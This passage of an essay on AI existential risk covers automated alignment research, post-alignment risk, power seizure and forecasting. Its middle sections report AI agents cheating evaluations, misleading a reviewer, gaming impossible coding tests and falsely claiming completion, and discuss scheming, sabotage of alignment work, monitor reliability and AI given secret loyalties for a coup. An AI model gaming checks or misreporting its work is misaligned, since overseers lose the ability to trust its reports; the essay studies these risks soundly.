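Which of the two people prefer often depends on how likely they think catastrophe is if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. Karnofsky thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without much more effort, so each modest improvement in standards or security improves the odds a little. People who expect AGI to destroy the world by default doubt that modest improvements, however many, will end the acute risk.

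### AI automates alignment research

Both a pivotal act and a defended society require someone to align a powerful AI first. Carlsmith's most important proposal is to use AI to help align AI. He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help develop more capable AI systems. In the safety loop, people use systems that are already safe to get better at aligning AI, judging its risks and holding back when necessary, which lets them use the next generation safely. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

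The relative speed of capability and safety progress matters a great deal. Suppose developers can safely handle systems up to twice as capable as the best one in existence. If the best system doubles in capability every four months, while the limit of what they can handle doubles every six, the margin will be gone in a year. Nobody can measure capability or safety this precisely, but the example shows why Carlsmith worries about a world in which AI does the capability research and humans still do most of the alignment research.

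The AI's work would include proposing ideas, running experiments, criticising the results and looking for signs of misalignment in other systems. It would have to be capable enough to help greatly but not yet able to disempower humanity, given the precautions in force. Carlsmith calls this range the "sweet spot". He wants developers to stay in it for as long as possible, because an extra month there would produce far more research than an extra month earlier. He concedes that the range may be narrow or may not exist. He also understands why people distrust anyone who races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, though he states in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he speaks only for himself.

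A misaligned AI might sabotage the research, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail even without sabotage. In the plan they examine, people and AI systems study the next generation of AI and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, that generation helps assess its successor. The plan therefore depends on turning a large body of research into one trustworthy estimate.

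It is hard to check whether a superintelligence is aligned. Researchers cannot safely test this by giving it the opportunity to take over, so they study honesty tests, weaker models and signals inside the network, and must judge how much these reveal. Such judgements are unreliable. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers might not get the chance to correct an equally serious mistake, because they might discover it only when a deployed system causes a catastrophe.

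Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make these errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Systems with the same training may also share the same blind spots. Suppose reviewers start with a 50% probability that a new model is scheming, and each of ten research papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on one false assumption and are worthless, the probability falls only to about 5%.

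They see two ways to train AI for this kind of work. Developers could train it on similar tasks that people can check, then predict how far the skill will carry over, or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones. Neither method is ready, because nobody can yet reliably predict what carries over, and existing ways of breaking up a judgement handle evidence that shares hidden assumptions poorly.

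### What the automated researchers achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the most direct test so far of AI as an alignment researcher. The test covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that would reduce it in a small model. The agents read the literature, wrote a short paper on each method before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and shared what they learned.

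The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. A method scored zero unless the model improved on all of the three to five tests for that failure. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. According to Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

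For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to pass it. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while each automated result was the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human proposals closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of the six. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

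A further experiment came closer to what Carlsmith has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, and the 65% comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on. A much stronger successor might behave well in the audit and differently elsewhere.

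Chen and colleagues picked these problems partly because they have public tests, and they say the results may not extend to research that people find hard to supervise. They did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Some tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor that caught them was another copy of Opus 4.8, and the agents did not try very hard to hide their cheating. The study is good evidence that AI can already speed up the part of alignment research that people can score, but it offers little evidence about the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

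### Agents that break the rules

Other evidence from 2026 bears on whether laboratories can trust large numbers of AI agents with important work. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude can cheat by taking a test's answers from a remote system and by picking out favourable results. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' published figures for other models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These are extreme cases, since such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder. But some alignment problems may also be extremely hard, and an agent that cannot solve one might report that it has.

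People can still catch much of this. When Opus 4.8 tries to misbehave, its written reasoning tends to show the attempt, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor found most of the cheating in the August study. Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models, and considers it critical that people can still monitor them. Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors to become harder to catch as developers give AI work that is harder to verify.

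Most of this behaviour looks like chasing a score, and none of it shows that the agents had a secret plan to take power. Still, automated alignment research would have many agents work on hard problems with a score to raise, and current models cheat under those conditions. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. A laboratory that wants thousands of automated researchers cannot assume that the group will behave well because one agent does.

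### Problems that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reject a general policy of concentrating on alignment and leaving other problems until later, even if an aligned superintelligence would be much better at solving them. They expect AI to compress perhaps a century of technological progress into a few years, and they argue that some of the resulting problems will arrive before AI is able or trusted to solve them. For example, someone might release a pathogen or use another new weapon of mass destruction before there is an aligned AI to help defend against it.

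Some opportunities will also close early. Countries may find it easier to agree on how to share power and resources before they know who will lead in AI. A government or company with a decisive lead has less reason to agree. If a small group used AI to seize power, an AI aligned only with that group's wishes would help it keep that power. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many problems can wait for better AI, so the practical task is to identify the problems that can't wait.

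### Why MIRI turned to an international halt

MIRI began a new programme of alignment research in 2017, and by the end of 2020 Soares judged that it had largely failed. In 2023 the organisation moved its main effort to policy and public communication. It wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands.

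Until then, MIRI had placed more hope in a solution that used aligned AI, because it thought an effective international agreement would be very hard to achieve. It changed its mind partly because it lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time, especially after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proved more capable than some of its staff had expected. Another reason was that the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had predicted. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

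MIRI kept its 2017 view that humanity must end the acute risk before making irreversible choices about the future, but it stopped expecting an AGI project to do this and began asking governments to. Soares and Yudkowsky also came to think that people should not try to align a superintelligence at their present level of ability. They would use the time provided by a halt to enhance human intelligence, and leave alignment to the enhanced people.

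Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI's help before anyone has made a very serious effort to automate alignment research. He is more hopeful than MIRI about that research and more doubtful that countries could maintain a long global pause. Like MIRI, though, he wants as much time as possible, because even a productive safety loop may not keep up if alignment is very hard.

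## Would the risk stay low once aligned AI exists?

If developers aligned a powerful AI and it ended the immediate danger, whether by a pivotal act or by strengthening society's defences, existential risk would be low for the time being. But for humanity to have a very long future, the risk would have to stay low for hundreds or thousands of centuries.

### Five premises

Rethink Priorities listed 18 premises that people may have to accept if they think that reducing existential risk, above all from AI, is overwhelmingly valuable. Most of them concern the present danger, the quality of the future or the moral weight of future lives. Five concern what happens after aligned AI arrives:

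1. It can solve the other existential risks.
2. It blocks any misaligned AI that appears later.
3. It stays aligned indefinitely.
4. Bad actors never control it.
5. No unknown danger destroys humanity anyway.

The first premise is more plausible for some risks than for others. An AI might predict the eruption of a supervolcano without being able to prevent it, but this would matter little because natural risks are so small. The premise is harder to defend for war between great powers, which depends on what governments want. AI could also make such a war more likely by speeding up arms races. For engineered pathogens, much depends on whether defence is easier than attack. If attack is easier, the AI would have to stop people from making the pathogens, which might take more surveillance than the public would tolerate. To keep a system aligned, developers may also have to limit its abilities,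 which might leave it unable to prevent these other risks.

Whether an aligned AI could block misaligned ones depends on how far ahead of them it is. A system that controlled most of the world's computing power could probably stop a new misaligned one. Nobody knows how large a lead an aligned AI would need, or which freedoms people would have to give up to preserve that lead.

To stay aligned, the AI would have to resist tampering, and its goals would have to survive each upgrade. If every new generation of AI had a 0.1% chance of permanently losing its alignment, the chance of this happening within a thousand generations would be about 63%. Lasting alignment therefore requires either an extremely low failure rate or a reliable way to notice and repair failures. It is also unclear what the AI should stay aligned with. Human values change over time, so an AI that kept its original goals perfectly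 might end up far from what people later want.

The fourth premise is stricter than necessary. A criminal who controlled one powerful system among thousands might do limited harm if the others could respond quickly, but controlling the only such system would be far more dangerous.

Nobody can test the fifth premise directly. A scientist listing threats to humanity in 1900 would have had little reason to include nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. There may be other unforeseen dangers, and an AI would have to recognise each one before irreparable damage occurred.

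As an illustration, Rethink Priorities supposed that all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and that each has a 75% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is then 0.75<sup>18</sup>, or 0.56%. At 50% each, it is about 0.0004%. Rethink Priorities warns readers not to give these numbers much weight, because the argument may need more or fewer premises, and some are more likely than others. Splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look improbable, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

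The premises also tend to be true or false together. An AI that could solve the other existential risks would probably be good at stopping misaligned AI as well. Consider only the five premises above, and suppose each is 75% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 24%. Suppose instead that their likelihood depends on whether defence is generally easier than attack, which has a 70% chance of being the case. If it is, each premise is 95% likely, and if not, each is 28% likely. Each premise is still about 75% likely overall, but the chance that all five are true is now 54%.

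### How far the risk must fall

Thorstad used a simple model of Ord's to calculate how much the expected value of the future depends on the later risk. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

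If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged, the gain is *fv*, or *f* centuries' worth of value, however high the risk was to begin with. For example, a 10% relative cut lowers a risk of 20% to 18%, which raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. Survivors can expect five centuries in all, counting the present one, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 of a century.

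If the risk drops to 0.1% per century after this century, survivors can expect 1,000 centuries. The same cut then gains 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 centuries. It takes the same effort and has the same immediate result, but it is 200 times as valuable because the later risk is lower.

A long dangerous period takes away most of this gain. If it lasts *N* centuries and the risk afterwards is *r*<sub>l</sub>, the value of the cut is

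*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>N</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>N−1</sup>*V*<sub>safe</sub>,

where *V*<sub>safe</sub> = *v*(1 − *r*<sub>l</sub>)/*r*<sub>l</sub> is the value of a future at the lower risk. The table applies the formula to a 10% relative cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century. The values are in centuries like the present one.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
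|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, illustrates the effect of a long dangerous period with the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts only a weekend. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to spend the money enjoying the time left.

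Even a large and permanent reduction in risk may not be enough. If aligned AI cut the risk in every century by 90%, from 20% to 2%, the expected future would grow from four centuries to 49, but humanity would still have only an even chance of lasting another 34 centuries. Reducing risk is worth somewhat more if each century is more valuable than the last. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the twentieth twenty times as much, and so on, the 10% cut in the first example gains half a century instead of a tenth.

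Thorstad disputes the claim that preventing existential risk is astronomically valuable, which holds only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He still accepts that some preventive measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

### Would people become wise enough?

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser as it grows more powerful. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains why humanity should become wiser soon, or how greater wisdom would lower the risk by as much as the argument requires.

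Thorstad considers two of the virtues, unity and patience. If humanity were united, governments would protect everyone instead of only their own citizens. But for a country with 5% of the world's population, this would mean caring about only twenty times as many people. For India or China, which each have more than 15%, it would mean less than seven times as many. He thinks the required change is orders of magnitude larger. Greater patience would make governments care more about future generations, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they were.

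A weakness of the calculation about unity is that it measures how much more a government would care about preventing catastrophe, rather than how far the risk would fall. A government that cares twenty times as much might remove nearly all the risk if prevention is easy, but it could not reduce the risk at all if prevention is impossible.

History gives the optimists some support. In *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Nielsen (2025) imagines telling people in 5,000 BCE that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. They would probably have predicted ruin, yet people went on to develop the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen accepts that better government helped a lot but thinks it would be foolish to assume that government will improve fast enough this time.

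Many people who believe in a time of perils do not rely on the argument from wisdom. One supporter quoted by Rethink Priorities thinks it more than 50% likely that civilisation will reach a robust state, partly because aligned AI would block misaligned AI. Thorstad deliberately leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions about AI for a single paper, so his doubts about wisdom do not refute it. He also became more cautious. In 2022 he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", while *High risk, low reward* concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

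### Institutions that do not decay

Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI's goals need not change in this way, because engineers can store many copies of them, compare the copies regularly and correct any that differ. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years or more.

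Such an institution could, for example, enforce a ban on certain weapons long after everyone who signed the treaty had died. According to Rethink Priorities, *AGI and Lock-In* also suggests that a dominant aligned AI would probably withstand challenges from misaligned ones, though Rethink Priorities considers such claims speculative. Karnofsky relies on similar reasoning, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls it one of the weakest points in his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

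The same technology could preserve a bad government as easily as a good one. People would also have to decide how much of the arrangement later generations may change. Later generations may abolish the protection if they can change everything, but they will be stuck with the founders' mistakes if they can't change anything.

Settling other planets might offer protection that doesn't depend on a single institution. Thorstad agrees that it would guard against asteroids and volcanoes, but these account for very little of the risk. A superintelligence able to take over the Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, since nothing travels faster than light, but building them would take many millennia.

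### Would a richer world buy more safety?

People might also become safer simply by becoming richer. Aschenbrenner set out a growth model with this result in an early draft and later developed it with Trammell. In the early model, some workers produce goods to consume and others produce safety. As Thorstad presents it, the hazard rate is

δ<sub>t</sub> = δ*C*<sub>t</sub><sup>ε</sup>*H*<sub>t</sub><sup>−β</sup>,

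where *C*<sub>t</sub> is consumption, *H*<sub>t</sub> is the output of the safety workers and δ is a constant. The exponents ε and β set how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety work lowers it. If both are 1, a society that doubles its consumption and quadruples its safety output halves its risk. If ε is 2 and β is still 1, the same changes leave the risk where it was.

As a society gets richer, it has more reason to move workers into safety work, because each extra good adds less to people's welfare and people with better lives have more to lose in a catastrophe. The risk can therefore rise for some centuries and then fall towards zero. Economists call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with a theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

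Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster technological development can reduce the total risk even if it raises the risk at first, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage and becomes rich enough to pay for safety sooner. Aligned AI could help society pass through these stages and grow richer much faster. But Aschenbrenner concludes that it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if risk rises steeply with the scale of the economy and research yields less and less.

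Thorstad considers the model one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several doubts about it. Most people who worry about AI and engineered pathogens think technology drives the risk, whereas in the model consumption does. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord and others think research on such systems would be a bad idea for that reason.

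The model also assumes that society divides its workers in the best possible way. In reality, a country with 5% of the world's population gets roughly 5% of the benefit when it pays to make the whole world safer, so every country has a reason to let others pay. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that governments may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that this fear does not go away when their citizens become rich. The model shows how wealth could bring lasting safety, but it gives little reason to expect rival governments to spend it that way.

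### Discoveries that no one can control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing and governing itself. Nielsen considers an extreme version, which he calls a "recipe for ruin". This is a cheap, easy-to-make technology that could end humanity, or at least kill more than 90% of people, though nobody knows of one today.

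Two worrying precedents suggest that people may discover something very dangerous before they have a defence against it, though neither comes close to a means of causing human extinction. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he refused to describe it. His remarks led at least two other people to produce plausible designs, though a builder would still have to obtain fissile material. In the 2000s, researchers accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that could kill even vaccinated mice.

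Bostrom lists four possible remedies:

- Restrict the development of technology.
- Ensure that the world does not contain many people with the usual wide range of human motives.
- Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
- Establish effective global governance.

Restrictions sometimes work. Scientists who had been working on components of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, publicly gave up the work after concluding that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and cause mass extinctions. But they were a small group that agreed about the danger, whereas a permanent ban would have to hold in every country.

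Changing people's motives seems even harder. If one person in a million were willing to use a recipe for ruin, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, some of whose leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse, had recruited more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s. Police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people.

Aligned AI could help most with policing and governance. It could watch for dangerous experiments on a scale no human police force could manage, and check whether countries were keeping their agreements. But a government with that much surveillance would be very hard to remove if it turned bad.

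### Nielsen's case against relying on alignment

According to Nielsen, the main danger from superintelligence is the power it gives, whether humans or machines use that power. Deep knowledge of nature has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but it also helped people build nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that can cure diseases will understand how to cause them, so its developers must rely on safeguards to stop it from helping an attacker.

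Safeguards on one system don't bind the others. Armies may want systems without them, and so may people who object to any limits on what an AI will tell them. They can also be cheap to remove. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available model much more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents. The result concerns an early model and doesn't show that anyone could have used it to cause a pandemic. (Present defences against such attacks come later, in the discussion of biological risk.)

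Nielsen also thinks alignment research brings the danger closer. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly for safety, but it made ChatGPT polite enough to be a great commercial success, which helped start a race towards superintelligence. He doesn't say developers should leave AI unaligned. He thinks companies will pay for most of the alignment work they need, and that other people would do more good by working on governance, on defences outside the AI companies, or on a slowdown.

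An aligned AI might keep the risk low by foreseeing dangerous technologies and refusing to develop them. Humans have sometimes foreseen such technologies. Physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists saw the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone had made them. Refusal would work if there were one dominant AI, or if every capable AI refused. But if a few developers build systems that don't refuse, someone can ask those systems instead.

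Nielsen's colleague Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the related objection that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, then aligning it is surely the goal. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only part of making the world safe, but admits he doesn't know how the alternatives would lead all the way to safety. Limited defences may only delay the danger, whereas an aligned superintelligence might provide permanent protection. How much alignment achieves by itself therefore depends heavily on whether there will be one superintelligence or many.

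### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

An intent-aligned AI can still be dangerous because it does exactly what its operators intend. The table separates this risk from the danger from misaligned AI, which does things its operators did not intend. It also includes a gradual loss of influence, which can happen with either kind of AI.

| Risk | What the AI does | Effect of making AI more obedient to its operators |
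|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Pursues goals of its own | Lowers the risk |
| Terrorist attack | Helps the attackers | Raises the risk if the attackers are the operators |
| Seizure of power | Serves a small group | Raises the risk if that group is in charge |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Does the jobs people give it | Little direct effect, but may encourage people to hand over more |

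A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse to help. If AI systems could do all these jobs and always obeyed, a president, a general or the head of an AI company might need very little human support to seize power.

*Here Are The Pathways*, an essay that draws on work by Davidson and colleagues, lists several ways this could happen. Someone might give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the public until the coup. The loyalty could also be open, for example if a head of state orders military AI to obey only him. Better surveillance could then help the new rulers find and suppress their opponents. Proposed remedies include audits for secret loyalties, tighter security around training and legal limits on surveillance. The essay describes the threat as newly formulated, with little empirical work on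 it, so nobody knows how well such audits would work.

Developers could reduce the danger by training AI to refuse illegal orders. Somebody would still have to decide which orders it should refuse, and a group that had already captured the courts or the legislature could make its own orders legal. If several rival powers had comparable systems, they might be able to stop a coup, but terrorists would also have more systems to steal or misuse.

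AI could also make a dictatorship permanent by removing the usual ways dictatorships end, such as the ruler's death, a mutiny or a popular revolt. So if AI can make institutions as stable as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, it is especially important who controls the AI when those institutions are set up.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. A company might let AI choose its suppliers because the AI gets better prices, then let it set wages and eventually run the business. A competitor that kept human managers would be slower and might go bankrupt. Each decision would be reasonable for the company that made it, and every system might do exactly what its owner asked.

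The same could happen in politics. Governments now need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives ordinary citizens some bargaining power. If AI did most of the work and fighting, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens. Citizens might still vote, but the officials they elected would depend on AI systems for information and advice and might no longer be able to judge whether the advice was good.

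Nielsen gives some early examples of people handing important decisions to machines. Trading algorithms contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system, Dead Hand, to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed its leaders. These examples show that people will delegate decisions with enormous consequences, but not that people are permanently losing control, since regulators can change stock market rules and a government can dismantle a weapon.

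It would be more worrying if people wanted to take decisions back and could not. Nielsen doubts that society could simply turn off Facebook or X, even if they did more harm than good, because so many people depend on them and powerful interests would defend them. A country that relied on AI could keep its options open by training people to do the essential jobs and having them practise regularly without the AI, but its costs would be higher than its rivals'.

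## Can better collective decisions lower the risk?

A country that keeps people in practice at jobs AI could do makes a sacrifice now to avoid a danger later. Governments and companies that often distrust one another would have to make many choices like this to get safely through an acute risk period, and people have a mixed record of making such choices.

### From noticing a danger to acting on it

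For collective decisions to lower a risk, someone first has to notice the danger, as biologists did with mirror bacteria. Decision-makers then have to judge correctly how serious it is and what would reduce it. Finally, everyone whose cooperation matters has to agree on a response and carry it out. In an outbreak, for example, a doctor notices an unusual pneumonia, epidemiologists work out how fast it spreads, governments agree to share data and limit travel, and hospitals and border staff do what the governments promised.

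A group that does three of the steps well can still fail because of the fourth. If it has a 90% chance of getting each of the other steps right but only a 30% chance of reaching agreement, it succeeds 22% of the time. Perfect noticing and judging would raise this only to 27%, whereas doubling the chance of agreement would raise it to 44%.

Better information can fix failures to notice or judge a danger, which mostly come from a lack of knowledge, but failures to agree or to carry out an agreement more often come from incentives. Suppose each of ten countries could make its laboratories safer at a cost of 3, and each country's upgrade is worth 1 to every country, including the one that pays for it. If all ten upgrade, each pays 3 and gains 10. But a country that refuses saves 3 and loses only 1, so it is better off refusing whatever the others do. More research on laboratory accidents would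 not help, because all ten governments already know the costs and benefits, but a penalty of more than 2 for refusing would make upgrading the better choice.

Information can still help with some problems that look like failures of incentive. A government may be willing to keep a promise if it knows that others are keeping theirs. It then needs inspections or some other way to check on them, which more facts about the danger can't replace.

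### How far ahead can people forecast?

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored tournaments to find out how to forecast world events more accurately. Several research groups recruited forecasters and gave them the same questions, such as whether President Assad of Syria would lose power by a certain date. Most questions looked a few weeks to several months ahead.

The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result for each possible outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)<sup>2</sup> + (0 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.08, if it happens, and 1.28 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 either way, so confident forecasts improve a forecaster's score only if they are usually right.

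The Good Judgment Project, run from the University of Pennsylvania, won by a wide margin every year. It trained people in probabilistic reasoning, put them in teams and used algorithms to combine their forecasts. After the first year, it also moved the top 2% of its forecasters, the first superforecasters, into elite teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the elite teams did significantly better than all other groups, and their members were more likely to share news and question one another.

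*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that the results of the top 2% of forecasters did not slip back towards the average in either of the next two years, which suggests that their success was not mostly luck. These superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Some of this advantage may have come from having excellent teammates rather than from individual skill, since the project put top forecasters on teams together.

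Decisions about existential risk often depend on events decades away, and there is much less evidence about forecasts that far ahead. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that many old long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score, and that the data needed to check them may be missing. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines a better set of forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would pursue nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

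Some of the long-range scores were surprisingly high. Specialists forecasting 25 years ahead would have ranked a country that went on to pursue nuclear weapons as riskier than one that did not about 97% of the time, and generalists 89%. But the researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly. Ranking countries correctly is also easier than getting the probabilities right. A forecaster who overestimates every country's risk tenfold still ranks them perfectly, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

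The 2022 tournament on existential risk brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Experts had estimated a much higher risk of extinction this century than superforecasters had, and the groups' similar accuracy gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Experts also underestimated AI in biology, which suggests that both groups could make the same mistakes.

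### What prevention is worth to people alive today

A government with a good forecast still has to decide how much to spend on prevention. Cost-benefit analysis, which agencies already use for road safety and pollution, puts a money value on slightly reducing many people's risk of death. Economists infer this value from how much people pay for products such as smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million per life saved, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

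Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war into a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. Since 5 billion is more than half of the world's population, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

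They propose a package of measures that includes protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate its value to Americans:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 of 330 million lives in expectation.
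2. At $7 million per life, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, whose share is worth about $517 billion.

The package is therefore worth its cost even if we give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley deliberately made several of these assumptions unfavourable to the package. They consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. With that reduction, the standard $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

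The package's effect is the number most open to doubt, and nobody has measured it. Shulman and Thornley defend 0.1 percentage points as a low bar, since the measures would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand ways the decade might go. On their cautious assumptions, the package's benefits to Americans already alive fall below its cost if the effect is less than about 0.08 points. That leaves little room for error, though the assumptions they prefer leave far more.

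The case for pandemic prevention is stronger because it doesn't depend on an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost.

Free-riding between countries can't be the whole reason governments underspend. The calculation counts only American lives, so the United States would gain even if it paid for everything. Officials may never have done the calculation, or voters may seldom reward politicians for preventing a disaster. Free-riding matters more for small countries. On the same assumptions, a country of five million people would gain only about $10 billion from the $400 billion package. Some larger projects would be worthwhile only for a coalition. Shulman and Thornley give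 the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 points, which would cost the United States more than it gained if it paid alone.

Shulman and Thornley also think cost-benefit analysis could win public support where an appeal to distant generations would fail. A government that fully acted on such an appeal might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley argue that the cheaper cost-benefit policy would lower existential risk by almost as much. It would leave out projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, but governments could fund these as far as citizens were willing to pay for them.

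### Two treaties

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

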